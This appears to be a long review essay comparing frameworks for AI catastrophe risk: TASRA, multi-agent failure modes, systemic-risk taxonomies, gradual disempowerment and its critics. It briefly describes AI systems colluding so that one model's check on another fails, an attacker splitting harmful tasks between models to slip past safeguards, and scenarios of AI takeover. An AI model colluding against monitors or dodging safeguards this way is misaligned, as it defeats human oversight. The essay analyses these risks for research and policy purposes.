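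Critch and Tsimerman offer no solutions, because any way of preventing omnicide gives someone the power to prevent it, and they did not want to debate who that should be. They also leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, which they consider slower and so less urgent. They are right that preventing all five kinds of omnicide is logically necessary for human survival, but it isn't sufficient, since people could still die out by having too few children. The taxonomy also excludes worlds in which people survive but have no influence.

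This taxonomy is less useful than TASRA for studying multipolar failure, because it sorts by intent instead of by whether anyone is primarily accountable. A laboratory that killed everyone through its own mistake would be in the same category as the robot economy. Wars go in the other categories, even if they escalate by themselves, because Critch and Tsimerman borrow the legal idea of transferred intent. If someone means to kill a few people and almost everyone dies as a result, the omnicide counts as intentional. In the flash war from Critch's 2021 essay, a false alarm sets off retaliation that both countries had ordered in advance. The flash war is therefore intentional and the production web is not, although Critch had offered both as examples of the same kind of failure.

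### What exhaustiveness guarantees

Both taxonomies are exhaustive in the same way as the classification in ARCHES but, as Critch and Russell acknowledge, this would be true whatever their questions were about. A tree that sorted disasters only by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also be exhaustive, but it would have no analytical value. Critch and Russell conclude that a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions.

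TASRA is more useful for choosing remedies than for discovering risks. Its types call for different remedies, from scrambling code to thwart criminals to creating a global overseer for the algorithmic economy, so knowing a harm's type helps in deciding whom to approach. But its most distinctive category was already in ARCHES, and its stories are imagined. Answering "no" to the taxonomy's first question would not lead someone to the idea that automated companies might form a closed loop unless they already suspected it.

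Critch and Russell also claim more for fault trees than NASA's engineers do. They write that engineers use fault trees to ensure they have covered all possible failures, but Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that the faults in a tree "are not exhaustive", because the analyst includes only those that seem realistic. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) add that the classical methods assume one can specify in advance how a system might fail. They consider this a poor fit for AI systems that do many kinds of work in unpredictable surroundings. TASRA avoids the problem because it classifies what people expected instead of listing failures. It therefore has a place for an unforeseen disaster but does not necessarily help anyone foresee it.

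### Harm from people who did not build the system

TASRA's questions are about a technology's creators, but a person can do great damage with a system that someone else built. In the drone example, the manufacturer intended the drone to deliver packages. The questions lead to type 2 or type 3 if the manufacturer never imagined an attack, and to type 4 if it foresaw the danger and sold the drone anyway. Critch and Russell discuss the case under type 5, which makes sense only if the criminal who altered the drone counts as its creator. However, their description of type 2 includes the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype.

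Counting anyone who modifies a system as a creator would settle the drone case, but not the case of a fraudster who uses an ordinary chatbot without changing it. Such cases are common. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 publicly reported incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Most arose from the way people used the system, and most harmed somebody other than the user. The sample is not representative, and the databases it came from record single events, so they would probably miss slow harms like those in most of TASRA's stories. Even so, the incidents show that a classification of AI harm has to account for users.

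Rewording the first question to cover both creation and use would cause a different problem. The fraudster and the chatbot company are not a unified group, so if both were accountable, their case would become type 1. Much other misuse of commercial products would also become type 1, and the category would no longer be limited to harms without a culprit. Classifying the creators and the users separately would work better. The chatbot company might then be classified as willfully indifferent and its customer as criminal.

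### Would two readers agree?

Self-Fulfilling Pessimism is hard to classify. A reader who takes the first question literally will answer "yes", because one team of scientists created the algorithm, and end up at type 2 or 3, but a reader who thinks about the employers and police will choose type 1, as Critch and Russell do. The 2025 taxonomy's unintentional story is also ambiguous. Robots deliberately kill the protesters, which one reader might see as an intent to kill, while another might say those killings don't count because most people starve. In the story about AI itself, a large part of humanity dies in a war between people who accept the machines' rule and people who reject it. Someone who blamed that war for the final outcome could use the first-match rule to move the story to one of the human categories.

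Neither taxonomy comes with a test of whether independent readers would sort the same cases the same way. Slattery and colleagues also lack such a test; they had a single reviewer code each risk and say they have not checked whether outsiders would reach the same answers. This matters because an incident tracker now uses their scheme of causes to sort real events, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

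Research on other classifications suggests that causes are harder to agree on than consequences. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, two people independently coded 150 of the cases. Their agreement was acceptable on the kind of harm but only moderate on what had gone wrong. TASRA's questions are probably even harder to agree on, since they concern what people expected and intended. In the X-corp story, even an auditor could not establish whether the company was doing harm. If regulators punished willful indifference more heavily than honest mistakes, a company would have a reason not to study how its product affects people, so it could claim that any harm was a surprise.

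*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* calls the categories in this literature, including TASRA's, "fairly subjective". It describes each risk on seven separate dimensions, including whether anyone intended harm and whether one agent or several caused it. A war between automated armies can then be classified as both intentional and caused by several agents, and nobody has to decide which question comes first. Readers might still disagree about whether the war was intentional, but this would not affect their answer about how many agents were involved.

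## Classifying risks by how AI systems interact

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* classifies risks by what can go wrong between AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. People who run groups of agents need to know this as well as who should answer for a harm, which is the basis of TASRA's classification and is useful to courts and regulators. Lewis Hammond led the paper's 44 authors, including Jan Kulveit of *Gradual Disempowerment*, for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They covered only dangers that arise, get much harder or change in kind when several agents interact, which excludes a lone system with the wrong goal. They found Critch's stories of catastrophe illuminating, but wanted "more concrete examples at a more modest scale".

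An earlier paper, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) by Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues, divides these risks into malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Hammond and colleagues point out that the competition in this scheme is mostly between firms or states rather than between AI systems.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure by whether people want a group of agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree. When people want cooperation, agents with the same objective can fail through miscoordination, and agents with different but overlapping objectives can fail through conflict. If two agents' objectives are completely opposed, every gain for one is a loss for the other, so they have no mutual benefit to miss. Collusion happens when people want agents to compete but the agents cooperate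 instead.

Miscoordination could occur, for example, when an ambulance comes up behind two self-driving cars. One learned American rules and pulls to the right, and the other learned Indian rules and pulls to the left. Both move to let the ambulance through, but together they block it. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to solve most problems of this kind, except where agents have no time for it.

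Conflict here means any outcome that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another. The fishery described earlier is a conflict in this sense, even if the owners are never hostile to each other. An AI assistant could also cause conflict by reserving a table at every restaurant in town and later canceling all but one, which few people would bother to do by hand. Hammond and colleagues think a good deal of ordinary life works only because people have limited time and energy, and that AI agents could remove those limits before anyone notices what depended on them.

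AI systems can collude without an explicit agreement. Suppose two gas stations across the road from each other each let a program set their prices. Whenever one program cuts its price, the other matches it within minutes, so the cut loses money without winning customers. Both programs can learn to keep prices high without exchanging a message. Collusion also threatens a common approach to AI safety in which one system checks another's work, because the check doesn't work if the two cooperate.

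More capable agents should be better at avoiding miscoordination, but conflict and collusion, both of which result from the agents' incentives, may get worse. This is relevant to Vanessa Kosoy's suggestion that people could ask loyal AI systems to design cooperative ones. Hammond and colleagues accept that AI could help settle human disputes, but add that it might bring more complicated disputes of its own, just as adults can stop children from fighting and still fight one another.

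### Seven risk factors

The kinds of failure describe agents that pursue their objectives competently. Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, which can contribute to any of these failures and to others that come from incompetence or weak security:

- Information asymmetries exist when one agent knows something relevant to a joint decision and another doesn't. The owner of a sound used car may be unable to sell it because the buyer can't tell whether she is honest.
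- Network effects come from the pattern of connections between agents. If thousands of companies' agents run on one underlying model, a single flaw can make them all fail together.
- Selection pressures decide which traits spread. If customers keep whichever negotiating agent beats the others most often, they may end up with agents that are good at bluffing.
- Destabilizing dynamics arise when agents keep reacting to one another, as trading programs did in the 2010 flash crash. Later studies concluded that the fastest programs did not cause the crash but did contribute to it.
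- Problems of commitment and trust arise because agents that can't make believable promises miss good agreements, while agents that can make them can also make believable threats. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated.
- Emergent agency means that a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has. One termite can't build a mound, but a colony can.
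- Multi-agent security concerns attacks that use several agents or spread between them. For instance, an attacker can give the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to a powerful model, and the openly harmful parts to a weaker model with fewer safeguards.

These factors can act one after another. In Critch's flash war, an information asymmetry sets off a destabilizing exchange, and a lack of trust keeps it going.

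A remedy for one of these problems can also make another worse. Agents built on different models are less likely to break down together, but more likely to follow incompatible rules, like the two cars. Agents built on the same model may cooperate more easily, because each can reason that the other will probably make the same choice, so cheating would leave both worse off. That similarity could also help them collude. A government that wants "cooperative AI" therefore has to specify which agents should cooperate, and on what.

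Hammond and colleagues side with Critch in his dispute with Christiano about what is possible. They write that capable agents can produce disastrous outcomes even if each is aligned with its own principal and their objectives are almost identical. The earlier example of a million systems that each give a tiny weight to controlling resources shows how this could happen. But Christiano could accept this and still doubt that real companies would meet the conditions for such an outcome.

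Hammond and colleagues support their categories with 13 case studies, some of which came out of a 2023 hackathon. Three are historical, seven come from published research, and three are new experiments, run because they could find no existing example. A case study shows that a category has at least one example, but not how common such cases are. No case study covers emergent agency. Hammond and colleagues knew of no example among advanced AI agents and call their discussion of it speculative. This is a significant gap for research on multipolar failure, because an automated economy that maintains itself without people would be the clearest example of a group with a goal that none of its members had.

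### Risks that change over a system's life

Hammond and colleagues say that their list of factors is not exhaustive and that some of the factors overlap. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) gives some idea of what the list leaves out. The three work at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute in Berlin, and the German research ministry funded the project. They sort 17 emergent risks, which cannot be deduced by examining each agent separately, into seven categories.

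The account relies heavily on feedback. Agents in a market both produce the price and respond to it. If their responses counteract a price change, the market settles down, and if they reinforce it, the change keeps growing. A mechanical watch has no such feedback, because the time it shows doesn't affect its parts.

Hammond and colleagues had already covered the subjects of four of the categories: communication, coalitions, shared resources, and simple risks that combine into complicated ones. The other three concern stages in a system's life. Start-up risks come from early mistakes that later decisions repeat. Limit risks come from habits that a group develops over a long time, such as herding, in which different agents come to make the same choice. Exit risks arise when agents leave a system that depends on them.

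A scenario about welfare payments shows how these stages can follow one another. A government agency's AI agent wrongly labels an applicant high-risk and shares the label with agents at other agencies. They adopt it, and their agreement looks like confirmation. The applicant faces repeated checks, and people in the same position begin to apply for less help. The system treats this as a fall in need, so budgets shrink. Eventually citizens, or the agents that represent them, stop dealing with the system altogether. No single party causes the harm, and by the end the data seem to show that policy is working.

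Darius and colleagues based this scenario on real automated systems, including Australia's Robodebt scheme, but they invented the network of interacting agents. Eight of their 17 risks come from this scenario and another about an electricity grid. Six come from existing research, and three from working through a general theory of emergence. Different scenarios might have produced a different list. Darius and colleagues acknowledge that their work is not comprehensive, and are unsure how much more coherent such a taxonomy could become.

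Three researchers who examined two settings in detail consider *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* the closest study to their own. They report a significant overlap with its list of risks and present exit risks as an addition, which its 44 authors had not named ten months earlier. Their work is therefore a modest outside test of the earlier list. The overlap is weaker evidence that the list was right, because the three researchers had read it before making their own.

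### Collecting what academics have written

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) compiled the list of risks in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* by reviewing existing literature rather than inventing scenarios. General-purpose AI means models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. The researchers searched three academic databases and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 after removing duplicates. Three reviewers screened these independently, leaving 86.

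The 13 categories of risk they drew from the 86 documents are control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. They separately list 50 sources of risk, including the ability to automate jobs and winner-take-all dynamics.

Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy has no category for multipolar failure, but it lists the elements of multipolar failure among its sources of risk. These include development races, failures that spread through connected systems, harm from interacting components when nobody can tell which one caused it, and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among many actors. Uuk and colleagues also conclude that systemic risks seldom have a single source and usually build up gradually, as climate change does. The academic literature therefore covers most of what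 worried Critch, but as contributing causes. For example, diffusion of responsibility is the first type of risk in TASRA but one of 50 sources in Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy.

Uuk and colleagues excluded blogs and websites from their review, so it could not have included the forum post in which Critch introduced the production web. They still encountered a similar idea through the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who warned in 2023 of a runaway form of capitalism in which companies run largely by AI compete beyond human control.

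Uuk and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose their search terms after a brief, unsystematic look at the literature, and that many of the 86 documents had not been peer reviewed. They based the categories on a rapid first reading and planned to follow it with a more thorough one. Their list records what academics worry about, but they took no position on whether any of the risks is plausible.

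### The production web in three classifications

Running one story through several schemes shows what each is good for. The table does this for the production web.

| Classification | Where the production web belongs | What is easy to see | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASRA | Diffusion of responsibility | Nobody has the job of watching the companies' combined activity | Why each company keeps automating |
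| *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* | Conflict, if the companies serve their owners; otherwise collusion, or outside the scheme. Selection pressures are the main factor | Competition favors companies that stop consulting people | How severe the harm is, since hoarding restaurant tables is also a conflict |
| Uuk and colleagues | Economy, power, control and irreversible change | How many parts of society it would affect | That these are stages of one process |

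The middle row has several answers because the classification depends on whose objectives count. If each company faithfully serves its owners, the failure is a conflict, as Critch maintained, because all the owners would be better off if the companies jointly held back. If the companies no longer care about anyone, their trade benefits one another at humanity's expense. This is unwanted cooperation and so a kind of collusion, although it is not secret. Christiano would say that each company's system had already failed its own principal, which is the single-system problem that Hammond and colleagues set aside. The scheme cannot settle the dispute, but it shows that the answer depends on whether the systems still serve their owners when the damage begins.

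The scheme also affects which response a reader would favor. A reader of TASRA would favor an overseer for the whole economy of algorithms. A reader of an analysis based on conflict and selection would favor agreements that companies can enforce, or rules that stop the least careful company from winning. A civil servant with the list of 13 categories might assign the labor market, competition and security to separate departments. Each department could do its job well without anyone checking whether the companies still needed people.

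In the older scheme by Hendrycks and his colleagues, the production web would probably fall under AI races. That category reflects the pressure on the companies, but the word "race" suggests that one of them wins.

### What governments have taken up

The European Union's AI Act is the only binding law among the documents discussed here. It defines a systemic risk as one that significantly affects the EU market, or such things as public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". In finance, systemic risk usually means that linked failures could bring down a whole financial system. The Act's definition also considers the scale of harm, but it focuses on the model's capabilities rather than on how failures are linked.

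This suits a law that places obligations on the companies that provide such models. According to Uuk and colleagues, the Act called for guidance by May 2025 on how providers should comply, and anticipated an official taxonomy of systemic risks. An explanatory passage in the Act does mention the effects of interaction between systems and the danger of a chain reaction across a city or a whole field of activity. But a provider can thoroughly test only its own model, and can't see how its customers' agents will behave among agents that run on a rival's model. A production web made up of many modest systems might not fit the definition at all.

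Hammond and colleagues want developers to stop testing agents only in isolation. Since rival companies may be reluctant to share commercially sensitive systems, they suggest that governments help arrange joint tests. They also ask governments to pay for research and support shared infrastructure, such as identity numbers for agents and ways to report incidents. For the most important systems, regulators could require automatic pauses, like those that halt trading when prices move too sharply. Liability law also needs work. If neither the developer nor the user of an agent could reasonably have expected it to cause harm, neither may be liable, and when several agents are involved, it is also a problem to divide the blame.

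Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* from Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) at the Gradient Institute. The report follows the institute's July 2025 report on how to analyze the risks of such systems. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, as a sign that concern about interacting agents has become mainstream.

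Reid and colleagues classify deployments by how far the agents are under a common authority. In the simplest case, one organization controls every agent, as when an insurer runs its own claims system. In what they call federated governance, several organizations put agents into a shared marketplace and accept its rules. In open environments, agents meet on the public internet and nobody is in charge. An insurer can switch off its own claims system if it finds a fault, but on the open internet it can only withdraw its own agent while the others keep running.

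Reid and colleagues advise organizations to work out which of these situations they are in, choose suitable safeguards, and decide whether to deploy the agents at all. They list tools that researchers and standards bodies still lack, including tests for groups of agents and standards for identifying them. For policymakers, they identify who could act on each risk and describe the gap where nobody can. They make no policy recommendations, and the report does not commit the Australian government to anything. They selected risks based on current evidence and did not attempt a complete catalog.

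The production web would pass through all three situations. At first, each company could still remove its own management software. Later, the companies would trade in markets with rules, and in the end no single organization could stop them. A government that waited until the danger was obvious would start work when it had the fewest tools.

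## The argument that human influence could erode without a takeover

The production web scenario is mostly about companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* extends the argument to culture and government, where Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if each AI system did what its operator asked. By October 2026 the idea had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, which illustrated it with an imaginary hammer manufacturer. The loss of influence would be structural and lasting, unlike the "situational disempowerment" described in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which a chatbot distorts one user's view of reality or her judgment of what matters to her.

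Kulveit and colleagues make six core claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on their side deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human labor and thought.
3. As the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
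4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from human interests, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The argument rests mostly on the idea that society serves people because it needs them. When a woman buys a coffee, the farmer, the truck driver and the barista have all worked for her. They didn't have to care about her because they were working for wages, and she can pay because somebody wants her work too. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit alignment. They think it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

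### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and workers have long received about 60 percent of national income. People therefore account for most of both production and spending. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. If AI can do nearly all mental work, workers may have no other tasks to move to, and wages would stop being the main way people get money.

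Competition pushes firms to replace workers with AI, but Kulveit and colleagues give other reasons for the shift. Employers must follow minimum wage and safety laws for human workers, and few such rules apply to AI. Expectations about AI can also encourage automation. A student who thinks AI will soon do accounting has less reason to train as an accountant, and a firm has less reason to train her. The resulting shortage of accountants gives the firm another reason to automate.

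Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first can lead to the second. Suppose that human incomes triple while the whole economy grows a hundredfold. People could buy three times as much at the old prices, but if automated companies bid up the price of farmland a hundredfold, the tripled incomes will buy only 3 percent as much land as before.

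### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and beliefs as things that spread from person to person and compete for attention. Harmful ideas can spread well, but they have always needed living people to hold them, so a belief that ruins its community tends to disappear with that community. This roughly limits how harmful a culture can become, but the limit would no longer hold if machines could keep an idea going without people.

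Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Other companies' models could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading, so the example shows only that a pattern can pass between AI systems through published text.

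AI could also speed up cultural change. Societies took decades to learn to recognize spam and online radicalization, and they might have much less time for the next such problem. Human art and custom could still flourish. Kulveit and colleagues compare this possibility to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, many of which produce remarkable work but remain marginal in the countries around them.

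### The state

States have needed their people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow historians who think this need helped produce public schools and voting rights. They cite "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can give less attention to their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position.

Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Automated forces would remove this check, and automated surveillance could stop a protest before it began. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft and interpret laws and to advise on which to pass. The laws might become too complicated for citizens to understand without AI.

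The comparison with rentier states supports a weaker claim than this. Income that does not depend on citizens seems to make it easier for a government to neglect them, but institutions that are already strong can survive it. Norway, for example, was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and remains one.

### How losses spread

Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections can carry any kind of influence, so the three systems may not correct one another. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to sway both politicians and public attitudes.

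A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose automation puts most people out of work, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can buy food again, but the government now has more power over them because they depend on it for income and it no longer needs their taxes. If people then ask the government to protect them from manipulative AI content, it also gains more power over what they read.

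This explains how a loss could spread once it had begun. But if the connections between systems are neutral, they can also spread improvements, and the systems start out fairly well aligned. The argument therefore still depends on the economic reason to expect the first large loss.

### Dependence and competition

The production web is a RAAP that competitive pressure keeps going. Kulveit and colleagues accept that competition would drive AI adoption, and they cite the production web as a close match for their scenario. But they focus more on what happens when institutions no longer need people.

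David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, explained the difference in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. In his view, countries that educated and freed their citizens gained stronger economies and better armies than their rivals because people were useful. Once people became an expense, treating them well would put a country at a competitive disadvantage.

The two explanations give different predictions for a world with a single government and no rivals. Nothing would force that government to automate, so there would be little to drive a production web. But if it did automate its economy and police, its citizens would still lose their leverage. If it depended on taxes from AI companies, it would also have a strong reason not to shut them down.

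The remedies differ too, because reducing competition is not enough if people have nothing to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and building AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the more a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it. They say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

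### Landowners and kings

People who no longer work might lose power even if they own shares in automated companies. As a warning, Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge on the English aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Duvenaud told Wiblin that the aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and often knew the entrepreneurs, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He added that kings once held absolute power and ended up as figureheads.

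Kings lost power less gradually than the comparison implies. The English executed Charles I and drove out James II, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later monarchs who gave up power peacefully knew what had happened to those who refused. If AI followed this pattern, some countries would fall violently and others would surrender, which is closer to an ordinary takeover than to a gradual loss of influence.

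Landowners fit the argument better, but not all of them declined. The Duke of Bridgewater built a canal to carry coal from his mines, and the Grosvenor family is still among the richest in Britain because it owns much of central London. A historian estimating how often old elites lose out would have to count the families that adapted as well as those that declined. Even the families that declined mostly kept their houses and legal rights, although the industrial economy hardly needed them. Their history supports the possibility of relative disempowerment but, if anything, counts against absolute disempowerment.

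Slavery is a harder case for the dependence argument, because plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers and still treated them with great cruelty. Being needed protects people only if they can withhold what others need from them, as free workers do when they strike. The argument should therefore be about bargaining power, which people can lose through coercion as well as automation.

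These examples show that legal ownership does not guarantee lasting influence, but not how likely people are to lose influence to AI. Duvenaud, who called himself an amateur in history and economics, acknowledged that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't keep a small share of the wealth forever. He expected a long comfortable period before land or energy ran short. The danger would come then, because an acre that supported one family could run millions of digital minds instead.

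### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticizes this scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller AI harms build up until society collapses. He argues that in both scenarios technology drives events while people remain passive. In both, each change reinforces the next, and nothing counteracts these changes.

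People would probably push back, as they have before. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička expects AI to divide society into groups that depend on it and groups that it has harmed. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union has strong worker protections and the Chinese Communist Party controls both the economy and public debate. If so, a single worldwide decline in human influence would be unlikely.

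He calls one possible outcome a "social singularity", the point at which society's reaction to the AI it expects becomes strong enough to redirect the technology, perhaps before the expected systems exist. A warning about disempowerment could therefore prevent it.

Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect and that a government that crushes a revolt can come out stronger. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden upheaval. He does not specify when resistance succeeds, which readers would need to know to choose between the two accounts.

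The dependence argument suggests an answer. When American screenwriters struck in 2023 for rules on the use of AI, they had leverage because the studios needed scripts. Once studios can do without writers, a strike gives writers no leverage. Resistance would then work best early, while most people still have jobs and feel little need for it. Kulveit and colleagues also reply that if some countries hold back to protect their people, the strongest economies may end up being the ones whose people have the least influence.

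Duvenaud thinks unrest might even speed up the loss of freedom. He told Wiblin that a state can tolerate protests when most people have to be at work, but might not survive if 30 or 40 percent of people had all day to block roads. Governments would restrict protest to protect themselves, and would no longer need to let people move freely so they could work.

### Would AI advisers give warning?

Carl Shulman argued in the debate over Critch's stories that honest AI advisers would alert leaders to a coming catastrophe. Tom Davidson takes a similar view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He guesses that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or from extreme concentration of power among a few people. He also doubts that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned systems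 might govern better and give people more effective control over their situation. He adds that people can respond to problems that appear gradually.

Defenders of the argument question whether the advisers would serve elected officials. An AI system in a ministry might be loyal to the ministry rather than the minister. Elected officials could then become figureheads like Britain's king, who can't decide how to spend the taxes collected in his name. Davidson's side can answer that officials would see this coming and change the system's instructions. They would have more chance to do so than a king facing a hostile parliament.

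A clear warning may also change little. Scientists have warned about climate change for decades, and governments have done less than the warnings called for. Some leaders might knowingly let machines inherit everything after they die in exchange for staying rich and powerful for life. Duvenaud adds that governments are unlikely to give citizens AI systems capable of organizing an effective protest, and would keep the most capable ones for themselves.

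The two sides also disagree about property. Davidson's side expects people to have AI systems invest for them, so that human wealth grows along with the economy. Critics reply that most people can't legally buy shares in private companies, where much of the new wealth may arise. That restriction would apply to AI systems too, so it better supports the claim that a few people will get rich than the claim that machines will displace everyone. A stronger argument is that people who live entirely on investments can't earn back their losses as workers can, so they depend on the state to protect those investments.

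### When one crisis makes others harder to handle

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales describes how AI could damage the institutions people need to act on warnings. A polycrisis is a group of crises that do more harm together than they would separately. Bales argues that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these harms will make one another much worse, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe.

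He supports the claim about interaction by describing four ways society could lose its ability to respond. Inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid exhausted hospitals. Rich people could insulate themselves from the damage and so see no reason to act. Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what is wrong. For example, a government busy with cyberattacks might lack both the staff and the public trust to deal with mass unemployment.

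Bales sees three routes from there to catastrophe. A few people could gain extreme power, AI systems could seize control of a weakened society, or people could hand over so many decisions that no one was in control. The third route resembles gradual disempowerment, but it begins with visible damage, whereas the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues could begin with prosperity. Visible damage is more likely to provoke the resistance that Jedlička expects.

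Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study. He deliberately leaves out most ways AI could help, such as by improving defenses against cyberattacks, and interactions that reduce harm, such as a dramatic accident leading to careful regulation. His account can therefore guide precautions, but it does not show whether harmful interactions would outweigh helpful ones.

### What humanity would be losing

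It is hard to say when humanity has lost control, because it has no government and has never agreed on its goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the ability to choose and revise goals; a working cycle of noticing, deciding and acting; enough capacity to deal with obstacles; and parts that do not work against the whole.

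For humanity, control means the collective ability to choose and revise the goals that determine its future. Chin and colleagues' example of success is the ban on ozone-damaging chemicals, which ARCHES also mentions. The ban allowed the ozone layer to begin recovering. They cite gradual disempowerment as the way this ability could fade, through many local decisions to delegate that each made sense.

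This definition separates control over AI from control over what happens to people. A population could lose control over what happens to it without any machine gaining that control, for instance if automated markets became too chaotic for anyone to plan around. Control can also be partial under this definition. Humanity did well at protecting the ozone layer but has done badly at preventing wars, so forecasters who say it will "lose control" need to specify which goals it could no longer achieve.

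### Could people get their influence back?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people must lose meaningful influence and never again have a realistic way to restore it. Heavy dependence on AI does not by itself meet the second condition. There is also no neutral way to decide how much lost influence is too much, since this depends on which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

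Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of human influence could last. Past tyrannies needed people to run them, so they weakened when they failed to meet basic human needs. A system that did not need people could ignore those needs indefinitely. This argument is persuasive about a society run entirely by machines, but less so about the decades before that, when people would still hold many essential jobs and could use them to demand changes.

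Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, suggests how people might pass a point of no return earlier. Institutions keep responding to the latest visible crisis and neglect slower problems. The experts who could have challenged AI decisions leave or lose their skills, and rebuilding that expertise comes to look like a waste of money. In Sahoo's simulation, institutions reach this point in 15 to 20 years without safeguards and in 25 to 35 years with them. The simulation models an imagined government run by advanced AI, so the figures illustrate its assumptions and are not a forecast.

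People may not notice this erosion in time. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, told Homeland Security News Wire in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* that people could lose their say if machines make decisions without them, join the groups that decide, or choose which options people see. He considers the last of these the hardest to detect, because people don't miss options they never knew about. He suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how wide a range of decisions each system handles.

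A falling override rate may mean that people have stopped thinking or that the recommendations have improved. An agency could find out which by mixing a few deliberately bad recommendations in with the real ones and counting how many its staff reject. To check whether the machine's list leaves out options, the agency could have a separate team list the options before seeing it.

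## Berkeley theorems on programs that read each other's code and machines with several owners

Critch and Christiano disagreed about whether loyal AI systems would manage to cooperate on their owners' behalf. Critch, Stuart Russell and their colleagues at Berkeley have proved theorems about two narrow versions of this question, one involving rival programs that can read each other's code before they act and the other involving a single machine whose owners disagree about the facts.

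### The Prisoner's Dilemma with visible code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the cooperator loses 1. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get nothing.

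In open-source game theory, the players are programs, and each receives the other's source code before it acts. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and neither owner can gain by switching to a program that defects, because the code would no longer match and the remaining copy would defect too. But this program is too strict because, as Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety*, it defects against a program that behaves identically but has different formatting.

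A program can instead try to prove what its opponent will do. In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and four colleagues showed that two programs of this kind can cooperate, but their programs searched for proofs of any length, which no real computer could do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that consider only proofs of up to k characters:

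- **CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection")** looks for a proof that its opponent will defect against it. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates.
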